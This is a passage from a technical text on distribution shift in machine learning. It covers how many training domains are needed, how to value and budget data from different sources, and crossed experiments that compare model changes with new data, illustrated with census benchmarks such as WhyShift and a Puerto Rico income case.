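Training requires more hospitals than testing because the team picks the model that does best at the hospitals it has, and some bad models will do well there by luck. With 1,000 candidate models, the chance that at least one model that fails at 10% or more of hospitals passes at all n hospitals is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.9^n$. This bound falls below 5% at 94 hospitals. By comparison, PACS offers three training domains at a time, and a model that fails in half of all domains has a one-in-eight chance of passing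 in three random ones.

Even the class of linear classifiers is infinite, so counting its models doesn't work. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) instead use the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters. Let τ be the highest error the team will accept in a domain, such as 30%, and α a margin. The class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some model has an error below τ − α in every domain on one side and above τ in every domain on the other. Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some model in the class has an error of at most τ − α in every domain, and make no other assumption about how the domains are related.

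Suppose ten hospitals use ten different scanners, and for every combination of these scanners, the class contains a model that does well on them and badly on the rest. Then the dimension is at least ten, and we can't tell from good results at nine hospitals how a model will do at the tenth. If every model has about the same error at every hospital, the dimension is at most one, and training data from one hospital is enough.

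The domain sample complexity is the number of training domains that a learner needs. To bound it from above, Dwork, Hu and Shao use a learner that picks the model with the lowest worst-case error over n random training domains. Let D be the dimension, and suppose each domain supplies enough records to measure errors accurately. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which the chosen model's error exceeds τ is at most of the order of

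$$\frac{D \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

They also prove that no learner can guarantee a share of failures below the order of $(D + \log(1/\delta))/n$, so the two bounds match up to a factor of $\log^2 n$. The number of training domains $n$ must grow roughly in proportion to the dimension $D$, and halving the share of failures takes about twice as many domains.

The lower bound applies to a slightly stricter error limit than τ, and to a family of domains that includes a few artificial ones. Without the artificial domains, the bound can fail. For example, if no two domains share any inputs, a learner given the list of possible domains can prepare the right answers for each in advance and needs no training domains.

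Ordinary ERM can fail at this task. Suppose one model has 30% error in every domain, and another has no error in half of them and 50% in the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, although it exceeds a 30% limit in half of all domains. Group DRO, which also minimises the worst error, did no better than ERM in DomainBed, but that result is consistent with this example because DomainBed measured average accuracy and its datasets had only a few domains each.

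The usual measure of a model class's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on nine features, it is 10. Dwork, Hu and Shao show that a class with VC dimension d has a domain shattering dimension of at most the order of d log(1/α), whatever the domains are, and that some classes reach this limit. A class that can learn one domain from a finite sample can therefore also learn to generalise from a finite number of domains.

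The logarithm appears because small differences in error are enough to shatter domains when the margin is small. Classifiers that predict 1 above some threshold have a VC dimension of only 1, but their error in a domain can rise and fall slightly as the threshold moves. The proof uses this to construct four domains that these classifiers shatter with a margin of one percentage point, or seven with a margin of a tenth of a percentage point.

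A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions, so this limit doesn't help a team plan how many hospitals to recruit. The domain shattering dimension may be far smaller, but it is generally hard to compute. A team can instead estimate a rough upper limit by counting kinds of domain. Suppose it can list reference domains so that every possible domain resembles at least one of them. Two domains resemble each other if any model with an error of at most τ in either one has errors in the two that differ by at most α/2. The dimension is then at most the number of domains on the list. A team that believes hospitals come in six kinds can plan for a dimension of at most six, but the true dimension could be higher if that belief is wrong.

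Sometimes a few numbers describe how domains differ. Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Domain Generalization*, give the example of satellite images whose appearance varies with climate and economic development. They assume that the best model changes smoothly with such descriptors, and train a network to predict how its parameters change between domains. The network can then produce a model for a new region from its descriptors alone. If this assumption holds, a team should collect data from domains that fill gaps in the range of descriptors. The number of domains to cover grows quickly with the number of descriptors. A grid with five levels of each descriptor has 25 domains for two descriptors and 625 for four. The assumption of smooth change fails at a state border where the rules for food stamps change abruptly.

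In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three image benchmarks, using either one, two or three real source domains or six domains made by mixing the styles of the real ones. The gap between target error and training error usually shrank as the number of domains rose. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where the gap fluctuated, and clip art in Office-Home, where the number of domains mattered less.

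This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for paying for more domains. A new domain normally adds more pictures, so quantity may explain part of the effect. The mixed styles contain no new observations. The gap can also shrink because a varied training set is harder to fit, even if the target error stays the same.

### When the training domains are not a random sample

All these guarantees assume that new domains come from the same population as the training domains. Large research hospitals are not a random sample of hospitals, and a rural clinic may differ from all of them. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) therefore lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. No learner can then guarantee low error on the target, because the training hospitals might resemble one another but differ from the target.

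A more modest goal is for the learner to do nearly as well on the target as the worst model whose error is at most β on every training domain. This guarantee is useful when the training domains are informative enough that all such models do well on the target. Otherwise, it allows a large error.

Suppose there are k training domains, the class has VC dimension d, and some model in it has an error of at most α in every training domain, with α below β. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled source records needed in the worst case is

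$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \alpha)^2} \; k \, \big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

With α at 5%, β at 10%, d at 10 and δ at 5%, this comes to about 520 records per hospital, or 52,000 for 100 hospitals. The calculation omits constants, so such figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

The total can fall if the team also keeps models that exceed the limit in a share γ of the training domains. The learner then needs records from only a random subset of the hospitals, so the factor k becomes 1/γ. Allowing failures at ten of the 100 hospitals cuts the total to about 5,200, but allowing a failure at only one does not reduce it, because 1/γ is still 100. Keeping more models weakens the guarantee, because the worst model in the larger set may do worse on the target.

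When the domains are a random sample, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu use the same idea to reduce the total number of labelled records needed for fixed error limits from the order of k × d to the order of d. The number of training domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, so this doesn't reduce the number of hospitals a team must recruit.

In the worst case, a few labelled target records don't reduce the number of source records needed. If the team will accept an extra error of ε, that number stays the same, up to a constant, until the target sample reaches the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. With the values above and ε at 10 points, that is about 1,300 records, enough to train on the target alone. Real problems are often easier than the worst case. In the earlier threshold example, a few target labels were enough to choose correctly between weighted and ordinary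 training.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers how many records each domain should supply. If E domains supply N records each, the bound on the average excess loss in the training domains has the form

$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{\chi}{E N}} + \frac{Q}{N}$$

where χ depends on the confidence level, and Q on the model class and the noise in the labels. The first term shrinks as the team adds domains, but the second shrinks only with more records per domain, because each domain needs enough of them to reveal its own best classifier.

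The bound requires about 1,940 records from a single domain, 275 from each of ten domains, or 91 from each of 100, using Zheng's illustrative constants and an ε of 0.1. However many domains there are, it requires at least 50 records from each. Zheng's simplified formula drops a positive term and gives 142 for ten domains instead of 275, so a team using it would collect too little data. Zheng reports no experiments. The bound for new domains has an extra term for the distance between source and target, which collecting more records per domain does not reduce.

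The minimum of 50 records per domain is compatible with skipping most hospitals because the two serve different goals. Zheng compares the model with a separate best classifier for each domain, whereas Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu compare it with single models that do acceptably in nearly all domains.

### What a record from another population is worth

If the team knows its target, it can compare possible purchases by effective sample size, the number of target records that would be as informative as the sample in hand. Suppose group z has share $q_z$ in the target and share $p_z$ in a sample of n records, of which $n_z = n p_z$ belong to it. Then

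$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_z q_z^2 / p_z} = \frac{1}{\sum_z q_z^2 / n_z}$$

The formula comes from estimating an average over the target population, such as a model's average loss, by averaging within each group and then weighting the groups by their target shares. If the values have variance σ² within every group, the variance of the estimate is $\sum_z q_z^2 \sigma^2 / n_z$, which equals $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. The divisor is 1 when the sample has the same mix of groups as the target, and larger otherwise.

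In the two-group example, the model does worse on group B, which makes up 10% of the source and 70% of the target. The divisor is 0.3²/0.9 + 0.7²/0.1 = 5, so 10,000 source records are equivalent to 2,000 target records. The table shows what 4,000 more records would add.

| Where the extra 4,000 come from | Records from A | Records from B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra records | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
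| Source | 12,600 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Target | 10,200 | 3,800 | 7,260 |
| Group B only | 9,000 | 5,000 | 9,260 |

The 4,000 target records add 5,260 to the effective sample size. The gain exceeds 4,000 because the new records partly correct the shortage of B records, which had limited the value of the 9,000 A records. Buying only B records works even better. To match the gain from 4,000 B records, the team would have to buy about 5,600 target records or 36,300 source records, so it could pay up to 1.4 times the price of a target record, or nine times the price of a source record, for each record known to be from B.

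One more record from group z reduces the variance by an amount proportional to $q_z^2/n_z^2$. At the start, a B record therefore reduces it 441 times as much as an A record. B remains the better choice until the sample has the same mix as the target, at 21,000 B records and 9,000 A records.

To buy only B records, the team has to recognise them before paying for their labels. This is easy if the groups are age bands or families of chemical compounds. Effective sample size can be calculated from each material's group without its label, unlike the pruning method for materials databases in the previous section. A laboratory could therefore use effective sample size to decide which family to calculate next. The groups still have to capture the differences that matter, because the formula treats all records within a group as interchangeable.

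If a group in the target is absent from the sample, the divisor is infinite and the effective sample size is zero. The employment model is an example, because its training data includes nobody over 25. More records from the same source would leave the effective sample size at zero, but even a few from older people would raise it.

### Spending a fixed budget

Usually the records also differ in price, and the team can choose a source but not the group of each person it recruits. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) work out the best plan for this situation in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*. If a record from source $m$ costs $c_m$ and the budget is $B$, the best plan is the set of sample sizes $n_m$ that maximises $n_{\text{eff}}$ subject to $\sum_m c_m n_m \le B$. Standard software solves this convex problem quickly.

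Their example is a survey to estimate average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. The budget is $1,000. A measurement costs $1 at an urban clinic, where 80% of people are active, and $2 at a rural clinic with the same mix as the state. Staff learn whether someone is active only after the measurement, from a questionnaire.

The best plan is to take 576 measurements, 152 urban and 424 rural, with about 228 from active people and 348 from inactive people. The formula gives the following comparison.

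| Plan | Urban | Rural | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 0 | 346 |
| Equal spending | 500 | 250 | 478 |
| Rural clinic only | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Best plan | 152 | 424 | 529 |

The best plan gains 6% in effective sample size over using the rural clinic alone, which lowers the standard error by less than 3%. That is a small gain for the extra work of involving a second clinic, although the plan gains 53% over using the urban clinic alone. The gain depends on the prices. If a rural measurement cost $3, the best plan would be 298 urban and 234 rural measurements, with an effective sample size of 384, 15% more than the 333 from the rural clinic alone. If a rural measurement cost more than about $3.66, the team should use only the urban clinic, even though its patients differ so much from the state's population.

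Matching the target's mix of groups is best only if the source with that mix is also the cheapest. When the sample already has the target's mix, one more record from any group reduces the variance by the same amount, so a little extra money is better spent on the cheaper source. As the sample's mix moves away from the target's, records from underrepresented groups reduce the variance more than other records do, and this eventually outweighs the price difference.

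Under the best plan, 40% of the people measured are active, compared with 25% in the state, so the estimator has to correct for the imbalance. If active people's index were on average four points lower than other people's, a plain average of the measurements would be about 0.6 points too low. Averaging within each group and weighting by the state's shares avoids this bias. Harding and colleagues prove that no combination of plan and estimator has a lower worst-case squared error than the best plan with this weighted average, apart from terms that become negligible as the budget grows.

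The best plan also depends on what the team wants to know. To estimate the averages of the active and inactive groups equally well, the team should weight the two groups equally in the formula. The plan then changes to about 600 urban and 200 rural measurements.

For prediction, Harding and colleagues pair the same plan with importance weighting. They show that the excess error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{dK/n_{\text{eff}}}$, ignoring logarithms, where K is the number of groups and d measures the flexibility of the models. For yes-or-no predictions, they also show that no method can guarantee an excess error below the order of $\sqrt{d\,q_{\min}/n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the target share of the smallest group. In the two-group example, the first expression is 2.6 times the second. Both are inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so raising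 it from 2,000 to 9,260 would reduce them by just over half.

The plan requires knowing each group's share at each source and in the target. A 1% relative error in these shares can increase the squared error by up to about 6%, which could cancel the whole gain over the rural clinic in the example.

The more serious assumption is that the distribution of Y within a group is the same everywhere. Here, active people in the city must have the same distribution of body mass index as active people in the country. For prediction, the joint distribution of inputs and outcome within each group must be the same. Harding and colleagues consider this reasonable if the groups are informative enough, for example if they are defined by disease, age and genetic markers. We can't use the formula to check this assumption, because it uses only the group shares.

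### Ranking sources without outcome labels

Often a team can't name the groups that matter, and sources differ in many small ways at once. Zhang and Rothenhäusler treat each population as a random distortion of a shared one, in which chance has made many small parts slightly more or less common. A decade of economic, social and medical change might alter a state's population in this way. Under this model, the random changes affect the relation of Y to X about as much as they affect the inputs, so a team can use the size of the changes in the inputs to estimate roughly how far the relation has moved.

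The data usefulness coefficient, ρ², is the share of the excess target error that a new dataset would remove if the team gave each dataset its best weight:

$$\frac{\text{excess error with the new data}}{\text{excess error without them}} = 1 - \rho^2$$

The team can estimate the coefficient using only the average of each input variable in the target, its present data, and the candidate source. It scales the variables to equal variance, then subtracts the present data's averages from the target's and, separately, from the candidate's. The coefficient is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of differences, so it is high if the candidate differs from the present data in the same direction as the target does.

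Suppose the target's averages on four variables differ from the present data by 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A candidate whose averages differ from the present data by 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.95, so it should remove nearly all the excess error. A candidate whose averages differ by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 has a coefficient of 0.02 and should remove almost none. In practice four variables are too few, because each acts as one observation of the shift, and the estimate becomes more precise with more variables. When the team already has several datasets, a partial correlation accounts for what the candidate shares with them, so a candidate that repeats them gets a low score.

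The same model leads to a rule for when to stop buying cheap data. Let S measure the strength of the shift between the source and the target. With $n_T$ target records and $n_S$ source records, optimally weighted, the effective sample size is

$$n_T + \frac{1}{S + 1/n_S}$$

so the source can never be worth more than 1/S target records, however many the team buys. If a source record costs $κ_S$ and a target record $κ_T$, the next source record is the better purchase as long as

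$$\frac{\kappa_S}{\kappa_T} \, (S\, n_S + 1)^2 < 1$$

Suppose S is 0.001, source records cost $1, target records cost $4 and the budget is $5,000. The team should buy 1,000 source records and then spend the remaining $4,000 on 1,000 target records, which gives an effective sample size of 1,500. Spending the whole budget on target records would give 1,250, and spending it all on source records would give 833.

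In the plans of Harding and colleagues, by contrast, the value of the urban clinic has no upper limit, and a thousand times as many urban measurements would be worth a thousand times as much. The difference comes from the assumptions about Y. If Y has the same distribution within each group everywhere, weighting corrects the whole shift, but if the relation of Y to X has also changed, some error remains in the source data after weighting. A team that is unsure whether its groups account for the whole shift should therefore be wary of plans that rely on a very large sample from a cheap source.

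Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested their method on US census records by predicting income with random forests. In one test, the target was the whole country, but the training data could come only from California, Pennsylvania, New York, Florida and Texas. Choosing each state's sample size by their method gave a much lower error than sampling the five states equally, which tended to do better than using a single state.

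In another test, the team had records from only 30 Californians and could add 1,000 people from one other state. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and adding data from states with higher coefficients generally led to lower errors in California. Weighting the two states' records optimally never did worse on average than pooling them.

The theory covers models that minimise a smooth average loss. It doesn't cover random forests, so the size of their improvement is hard to predict, although the ranking of sources was still accurate. The estimates are unstable in small samples and when there are more candidate sources than input variables. All these tests use income in US states, and the method may do worse where populations differ more sharply.

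### Matching the rule to the diagnosis

Which rule to use depends on why the model does badly on the target. For each cause, the table lists the data to collect and when the rule misleads.

| Diagnosis | What to buy | How to choose | When the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups are rare in the source, and Y has the same distribution within each group | Records from the rare groups, or the best mix of sources | Effective sample size per dollar | The groups omit a variable that affects Y |
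| Some target inputs never occur in the source | Labels from the missing region | Cover every part of the region that may have its own rule | The region has more such parts than the team expects |
| Sources differ in many small ways | The source that best complements the present data | Data usefulness coefficient | The relation has changed in one systematic way |
| The relation has changed systematically | Target labels or a missing feature | Labelled trial samples | The trial samples do not represent the target |
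| Future targets are unknown | More domains | Domain shattering dimension, or a count of kinds of domain | New domains come from a different population |

Before buying records from a rare group, the team should check that the model isn't too inflexible, like the shallow trees in the employment experiments.

A systematic change in the relation of Y to X causes the most trouble, because both effective sample size and the usefulness coefficient can then lead a team to collect the wrong data. In the earlier example, 46% of people in West Virginia and 55% of people in Maryland with the same recorded inputs have jobs. If the team treats these people as one group, effective sample size gives a West Virginia record the same value as a Maryland one. But if the team pools more than 1.25 West Virginia records with each Maryland record, fewer than half the people in the pool have jobs. The model then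 predicts "no job" for all of them, which is wrong for most of those in Maryland, and a larger sample in the same proportions makes this result more likely.

Pooling 300 Maryland records with 10,000 from West Virginia gives an employed share of about 46%. The 300 Maryland records would do better on their own. In 95% of random samples of about 270 such people from Maryland, the majority has a job, so the model would usually learn the right guess. Adding the education column would help more, and it requires no new people if the team can return to those it has already surveyed. Neither rule can estimate the benefit of adding that column, because both apply only to a fixed set of columns.

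The usefulness coefficient fails in a similar way when two states have populations with the same averages but different income limits for food stamps. The averages contain no information about the limit, so a state with the wrong rule can have the highest coefficient. The random-shift assumption excludes this case because it requires many small independent changes, and a change in the law is one large change. Zhang and Rothenhäusler support the assumption with an assessment of it across 650 studies and 65 sites, but that can't establish whether it holds for a particular pair of states.

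A labelled trial sample from the target is a more direct check. The team trains a separate model on a small sample from each candidate source and compares the models on the same target cases. Suppose two of these models disagree on 20% of cases, and one is nine percentage points more accurate. With 200 labelled target cases, the difference is about 2.9 times its standard error, so the better model will almost certainly score higher. In most applications, 200 labels would be too few to train a good model, but the team can use them to avoid buying thousands of records from a state with different rules.

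## Comparing model changes and new data in one experiment

A labelled trial sample can also help a team decide whether to buy data or improve the model first. To decide, the team has to try both remedies on the same problem, separately and together. It can't compare one paper's gain from a new training method with another paper's gain from new data, because the targets, baselines and tuning differ.

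### The crossed experiment

A crossed experiment trains every version of the model on every version of the data. The smallest has two models and two datasets, so it needs four training runs. In the two-group example, suppose the better model gives more weight to group B and has better-chosen settings. Suppose also that the new data are extra labelled records from B. The target errors might then be as follows.

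| | Present data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Better model | 11.6% | 8.0% |

The reference model has a target error of 7.1%, so the initial target excess error is 8.4 points. Without the reference model, the team would know that the two remedies together removed 7.5 points, but not that only 0.9 remained. A better model from a richer class would need its own reference model.

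All four models need equal tuning. The best settings for 1,000 records may work poorly for 5,000, so the team should search again in each cell, with the same number of attempts and the same information for choosing between settings. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares two kinds of robust training mathematically and finds that which one does better depends critically on how their settings are chosen. It therefore makes the comparison under fixed assumptions about what the modeller knows of the shift.

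The experiment can use target labels for training, choosing settings and testing, and each use needs its own records. Labels used to choose settings count as data, so a team that has them should run the search for settings twice, once with only source labels and once with the target labels.

The test set also has to be large enough to measure the smallest difference that matters. With the new data, the better model lowers the error by only one point, from 9.0% to 8.0%. If the outcome is yes or no and the two models disagree on 5% of cases, the standard error of that difference is 0.7 points with 1,000 test cases, which is too imprecise. With 4,000 cases it falls to 0.35 points. Repeating each training run with several random seeds shows how much of a measured difference comes from chance in training.

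Finally, the team should record the resources each change requires, including those needed after training. A larger network uses more computing for every prediction, and a new column needs a value for every future case.

### Why the credit depends on the order

If the team improves the model first, the error falls by 3.9 points, and adding the new data then removes another 3.6. If it adds the data first, the data remove 6.5 points and the better model removes only 1.0. Model design could therefore be credited with 52% of the improvement in a paper that used the first order and 13% in one that used the second, although both started and finished with the same models.

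| | Applied first | Applied second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 3.9 | 1.0 | 2.45 |
| New data | 6.5 | 3.6 | 5.05 |

The better model and the new data correct some of the same error. Of the 8.4 points of target excess error, only the better model removes 1.0, only the new data removes 3.6, either one alone removes 2.9, and neither removes 0.9. The averages are Shapley values, as in the method that divided a loss among causes, and they split the 2.9 points equally between the model and the data.

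The average is useful for summarizing many shifts or studies, because the two shares always add up to the whole improvement and don't depend on which remedy is applied first. It is a poor guide to what to buy next. A team that already has the new data and relies on the average will expect 2.45 points from the better model but get 1.0. The right figure for this decision is the gain over the team's current system, divided by the cost. If the better model costs $6,000 and the data $20,000, a team with neither gains more per dollar by buying the model first, at 0.65 points per $1,000 against 0.33 for the data.

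A report whose readers may start from different baselines should give the range of effects, here 1.0 to 3.9 points for the model change and 3.6 to 6.5 for the new data. The range matters most when it is wide compared with the average, as it is for the model change. Each added change doubles the number of training runs, so five changes need 32 runs before any repeats. The amount of new data can also vary, so a team that could buy half as many records should add a column for that amount to the experiment.

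### WhyShift

Liu and colleagues tried both model changes and new data on shifts in census and traffic data. For their benchmark, WhyShift, they tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The methods include logistic regression, neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness between groups. For each pair of source and target, they tried up to 200 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data.

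The table covers the seven pairs studied most closely. The second column gives the share of the loss that DISDE, the decomposition described earlier, attributes to a change in how Y depends on X. XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, had source accuracy within half a point of the best in every row, so it is roughly what a team without target labels would have chosen.

| Shift | Loss from changed relation | XGBoost, source (%) | XGBoost, target (%) | Best of 22 methods, target (%) |
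|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 81.4 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 80.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 |
| Length of taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 86.5 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 85.8 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 86.6 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 79.0 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
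| Income, younger to older people | 0% | 92.6 | 81.6 | 82.5 |

In six of the seven rows, even the method that happened to do best on the target gained no more than 2.3 points over XGBoost, while the losses ranged from 7 to 21 points. The best method was also different in nearly every row. For example, it was logistic regression in Oregon and a support vector machine in Bogotá.

In Hawaii, the best methods were versions of DRO, and they recovered most of the loss, but robust training may not have made the models better at predicting who moves house. One of these methods scored 78.6% with a standard deviation of 0.0 across ten trained models, which is what would happen if every model gave everyone in Hawaii the same answer.

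Liu and colleagues found that a changed relation was the main cause of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy. In 70.2% of those pairs, it caused over 60% of the loss. The smallest number of pairs that fits both percentages is 47, with 41 meeting the first condition and 33 the second. The paper is inconsistent about the first share, giving it as 80% in the introduction and 87.2% in a later passage, both times out of 169 pairs that lost more than eight points. Neither statement can be right as written, because according to the appendix, 169 is the number of all pairs in the natural settings, however much they lost.

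The 80% probably comes from a wider count. The appendix lists 22 settings and the pairs in each that lost more than five points. Across all the settings, a changed relation dominates in 280 of 350 pairs, or exactly 80%. But the list also contains an error, because it shows 31 large losses for a source with only 13 possible targets. So 87.2% is the better figure for large losses, although the pairs share a few source populations and are far from independent.

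In the revised study, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class (tree ensembles instead of neural networks, for example) and settings affected performance more than the details of the robust objective did. Ordinary design choices also mattered most in DomainBed.

In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides on this work, Namkoong suggests a reason: the worst-case distribution that DRO guards against need not resemble any real state. When the researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution constructed by one DRO method, accuracy in the actual target states fell sharply.

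### English proficiency in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues studied the effect of new data mainly on one shift. They trained a model on data from 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied it in Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000 labelled records. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points, from 81.7% to 71.4%, mostly because the relation between people's characteristics and their income was different there.

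To find out where the relation had changed, the researchers fitted one model to the Californian records and another to the Puerto Rican ones, weighting both samples towards inputs common to the two places. They then trained a small decision tree to predict how far the two models' predictions differed. The predictions differed most for people with a college education in fields such as management, business, law and teaching. Jobs in these fields usually require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected that the model lacked a measure of how well a person speaks English.

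The census has such a question, but the standard version of the dataset leaves it out. With the answer added as a column, the model's accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which cut the loss to 2.1 points. The new column improved target accuracy for all 22 methods. It made no significant difference for the same models in South Dakota, where few people would have trouble with English.

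This part of the study is a crossed experiment that trains every method with and without the new column. Adding the column raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico by 8.3 points, while changing the method without adding the column raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points. The column would almost certainly still give the larger gain whichever change was made first.

The experiment has no reference model, however, and including one would have made the English column look less effective. In the census data, 89.4% of the Puerto Ricans earn $50,000 or less, compared with 58.9% of the Californians. A model that predicted $50,000 or less for everyone in Puerto Rico would be right 89.4% of the time, nearly ten points more often than the model with the English column. The reference model's error can't be higher than 10.6%, so the target excess error was at least 18.0 points before the column was added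 and at least 9.7 afterwards. Adding English proficiency removed 80% of the loss between California and Puerto Rico, but at most 46% of the target excess error.

A model that predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000 is useless in practice because it can't identify any high earners, but its score suggests another explanation for the gain. In California, people who speak little English tend to earn less, so a model with the new language column would lower its predictions for most Puerto Ricans. That would raise accuracy wherever incomes are low, even if language explained little about who earns more within Puerto Rico. The published share of Puerto Ricans who earn more than $50,000 might have corrected the predictions as well or better, with almost no effort. Comparing the two corrections would require a measure that counts mistakes about high earners separately.

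### The trial of 250 targeted records

Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which target records are added. They trained five ordinary methods on the 20,000 Californian records alone, on those plus 250 random records from Puerto Rico, and on those plus 250 records from the group where the relation had changed most. The targeted records raised accuracy more than the random ones, and the same was true with 100, 200 and 300 records.

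This supports the rule of collecting records from the group where they would improve the model most, but it leaves out the labelled target records needed to find that group. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 available, and a team with that many could train on all of them instead of selecting 250. They also note that two of their methods overfitted when used to locate the group from small samples, and that they had to use a random forest instead. The trial is most relevant to a team that has labels from a first round of collection and is planning a second.

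The experiment may understate the benefit of the new data, because Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings on Californian records and kept them fixed when they added the Puerto Rican ones. Only 250 of the more than 20,000 records were Puerto Rican, so a method might have needed different settings, or extra weight on those records, to benefit fully from them.

### Whether the comparison was fair

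Liu and colleagues conclude that data-based remedies can be more effective than new algorithms, and Namkoong concludes the same in his slides. The Puerto Rico results support this, but the two remedies relied on different information. The researchers chose the English column after studying labelled records from Puerto Rico, and they knew that people in the two places speak different languages. In the main comparison, the 22 methods had only Californian data.

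DRO and the tree ensembles improved notably when they could use Puerto Rican labels to choose their settings, but the rebalancing and fairness methods did not improve much. Robust training had therefore seemed weak partly because it lacked a good way to choose its settings, a problem invariant risk minimisation also had on the coloured digits. Target labels reduced this problem, so the improvement is due partly to the labels and partly to the methods.

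Knowledge of the target can also shape the training objective. A robust method can guard against changes in a few chosen variables instead of all of them. Namkoong describes a test of this on the insurance data from Nebraska and Louisiana, where the relation between income and coverage had changed most. The method's performance varied a lot with the variables chosen. A diagnosis that identifies a missing column might therefore also help in choosing a better robust method, and a fair comparison would use the diagnosis for both the model change and the new data.

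A sensible team would study the target before choosing a remedy, so 8.3 points is a reasonable estimate of what the right column was worth in Puerto Rico. It isn't an estimate of what a search for columns will usually gain, because a team may try several candidates before one works, and the failures cost money too. Liu and colleagues describe their case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

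A stricter version would split the 4,000 records in half. The team would use the first half to diagnose the shift, choose a column, design a robust objective and tune every method, and the second half only for the final test.

### What 32 target labels can add

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to giving every method the same information. Every method could use 32 labelled target records to choose its settings. The study compared 22 methods in 261,000 configurations on three of the census tasks (income, change of address and public health insurance). It used every pair of source and target among the 50 states and one further census area, which gave 7,650 pairs across the three tasks.

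Their own method writes each census record as a sentence, such as "The age is 40", and a language model converts the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network then learns to predict the outcome from the embedding. The language model has learned from a large amount of text what words like "teacher" and "Louisiana" tend to be associated with, so its weights count as new data, even though the census records are unchanged.

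Zeng and colleagues measured performance with the macro F1 score, which gives the rarer outcome as much weight as the common one, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone scores badly. On the 500 pairs per task with the strongest conditional shift, replacing the usual columns with embeddings raised the small network's score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for change of address, but lowered it for health insurance.

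For health insurance, training the network further on another 32 labelled records from the target raised the score by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs and put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. Across all 2,550 pairs for that task, the average gain was only 1.2 points. Reporting only the overall average would have missed most of the value of target labels, because they matter most where the relation has changed.

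The network beat XGBoost, but the comparison wasn't fair because the network used 64 target labels and XGBoost used 32. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues compared two versions of the network that each used 64 labels. One used all 64 to choose settings, and the other used 32 to choose settings and 32 for further training. Splitting the labels was clearly better for change of address and health insurance, but only slightly better for income. So the further training helped, not just the extra labels. The choice of training technique mattered much less, with one exception.

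Describing the target state to the model improved its predictions less reliably than adding labels did. The researchers added an embedding of Wikipedia's text about each state's economy. Together with the further training, this raised the average score for predicting health insurance by 1.4 points but lowered the score for predicting a change of address.

In practice, a team would have to collect more than 32 labels, because the records for choosing settings contained equal numbers of each outcome, and a team can arrange that only after it knows the outcomes. In a place like Puerto Rico, where 10.6% of people earn more than $50,000, a team would have to ask about 150 people on average to find 16 who do.

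### Foundation models for tables

Since 2024, developers have released many tabular foundation models, which have learned from a huge number of tables how to make predictions for a new one. Such a model takes the labelled training records as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training. TabPFN, the best known, learned from synthetic tables that a program generated. It therefore counts as model design under the rule for hand-written simulators, whereas the language model that Zeng and colleagues used counts as data.

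Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three tasks from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023): predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a child has high blood lead levels, and whether a person votes. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, the c-statistic introduced earlier. Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models with higher source scores tended to have higher target scores, but their scores did not fall any less.

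These smaller losses can't be compared with the ten points lost in Puerto Rico because the two measures differ. The area under the curve depends only on how a model ranks cases. If one outcome simply became rarer, the ranking could stay just as good while accuracy fell because the threshold was now wrong.

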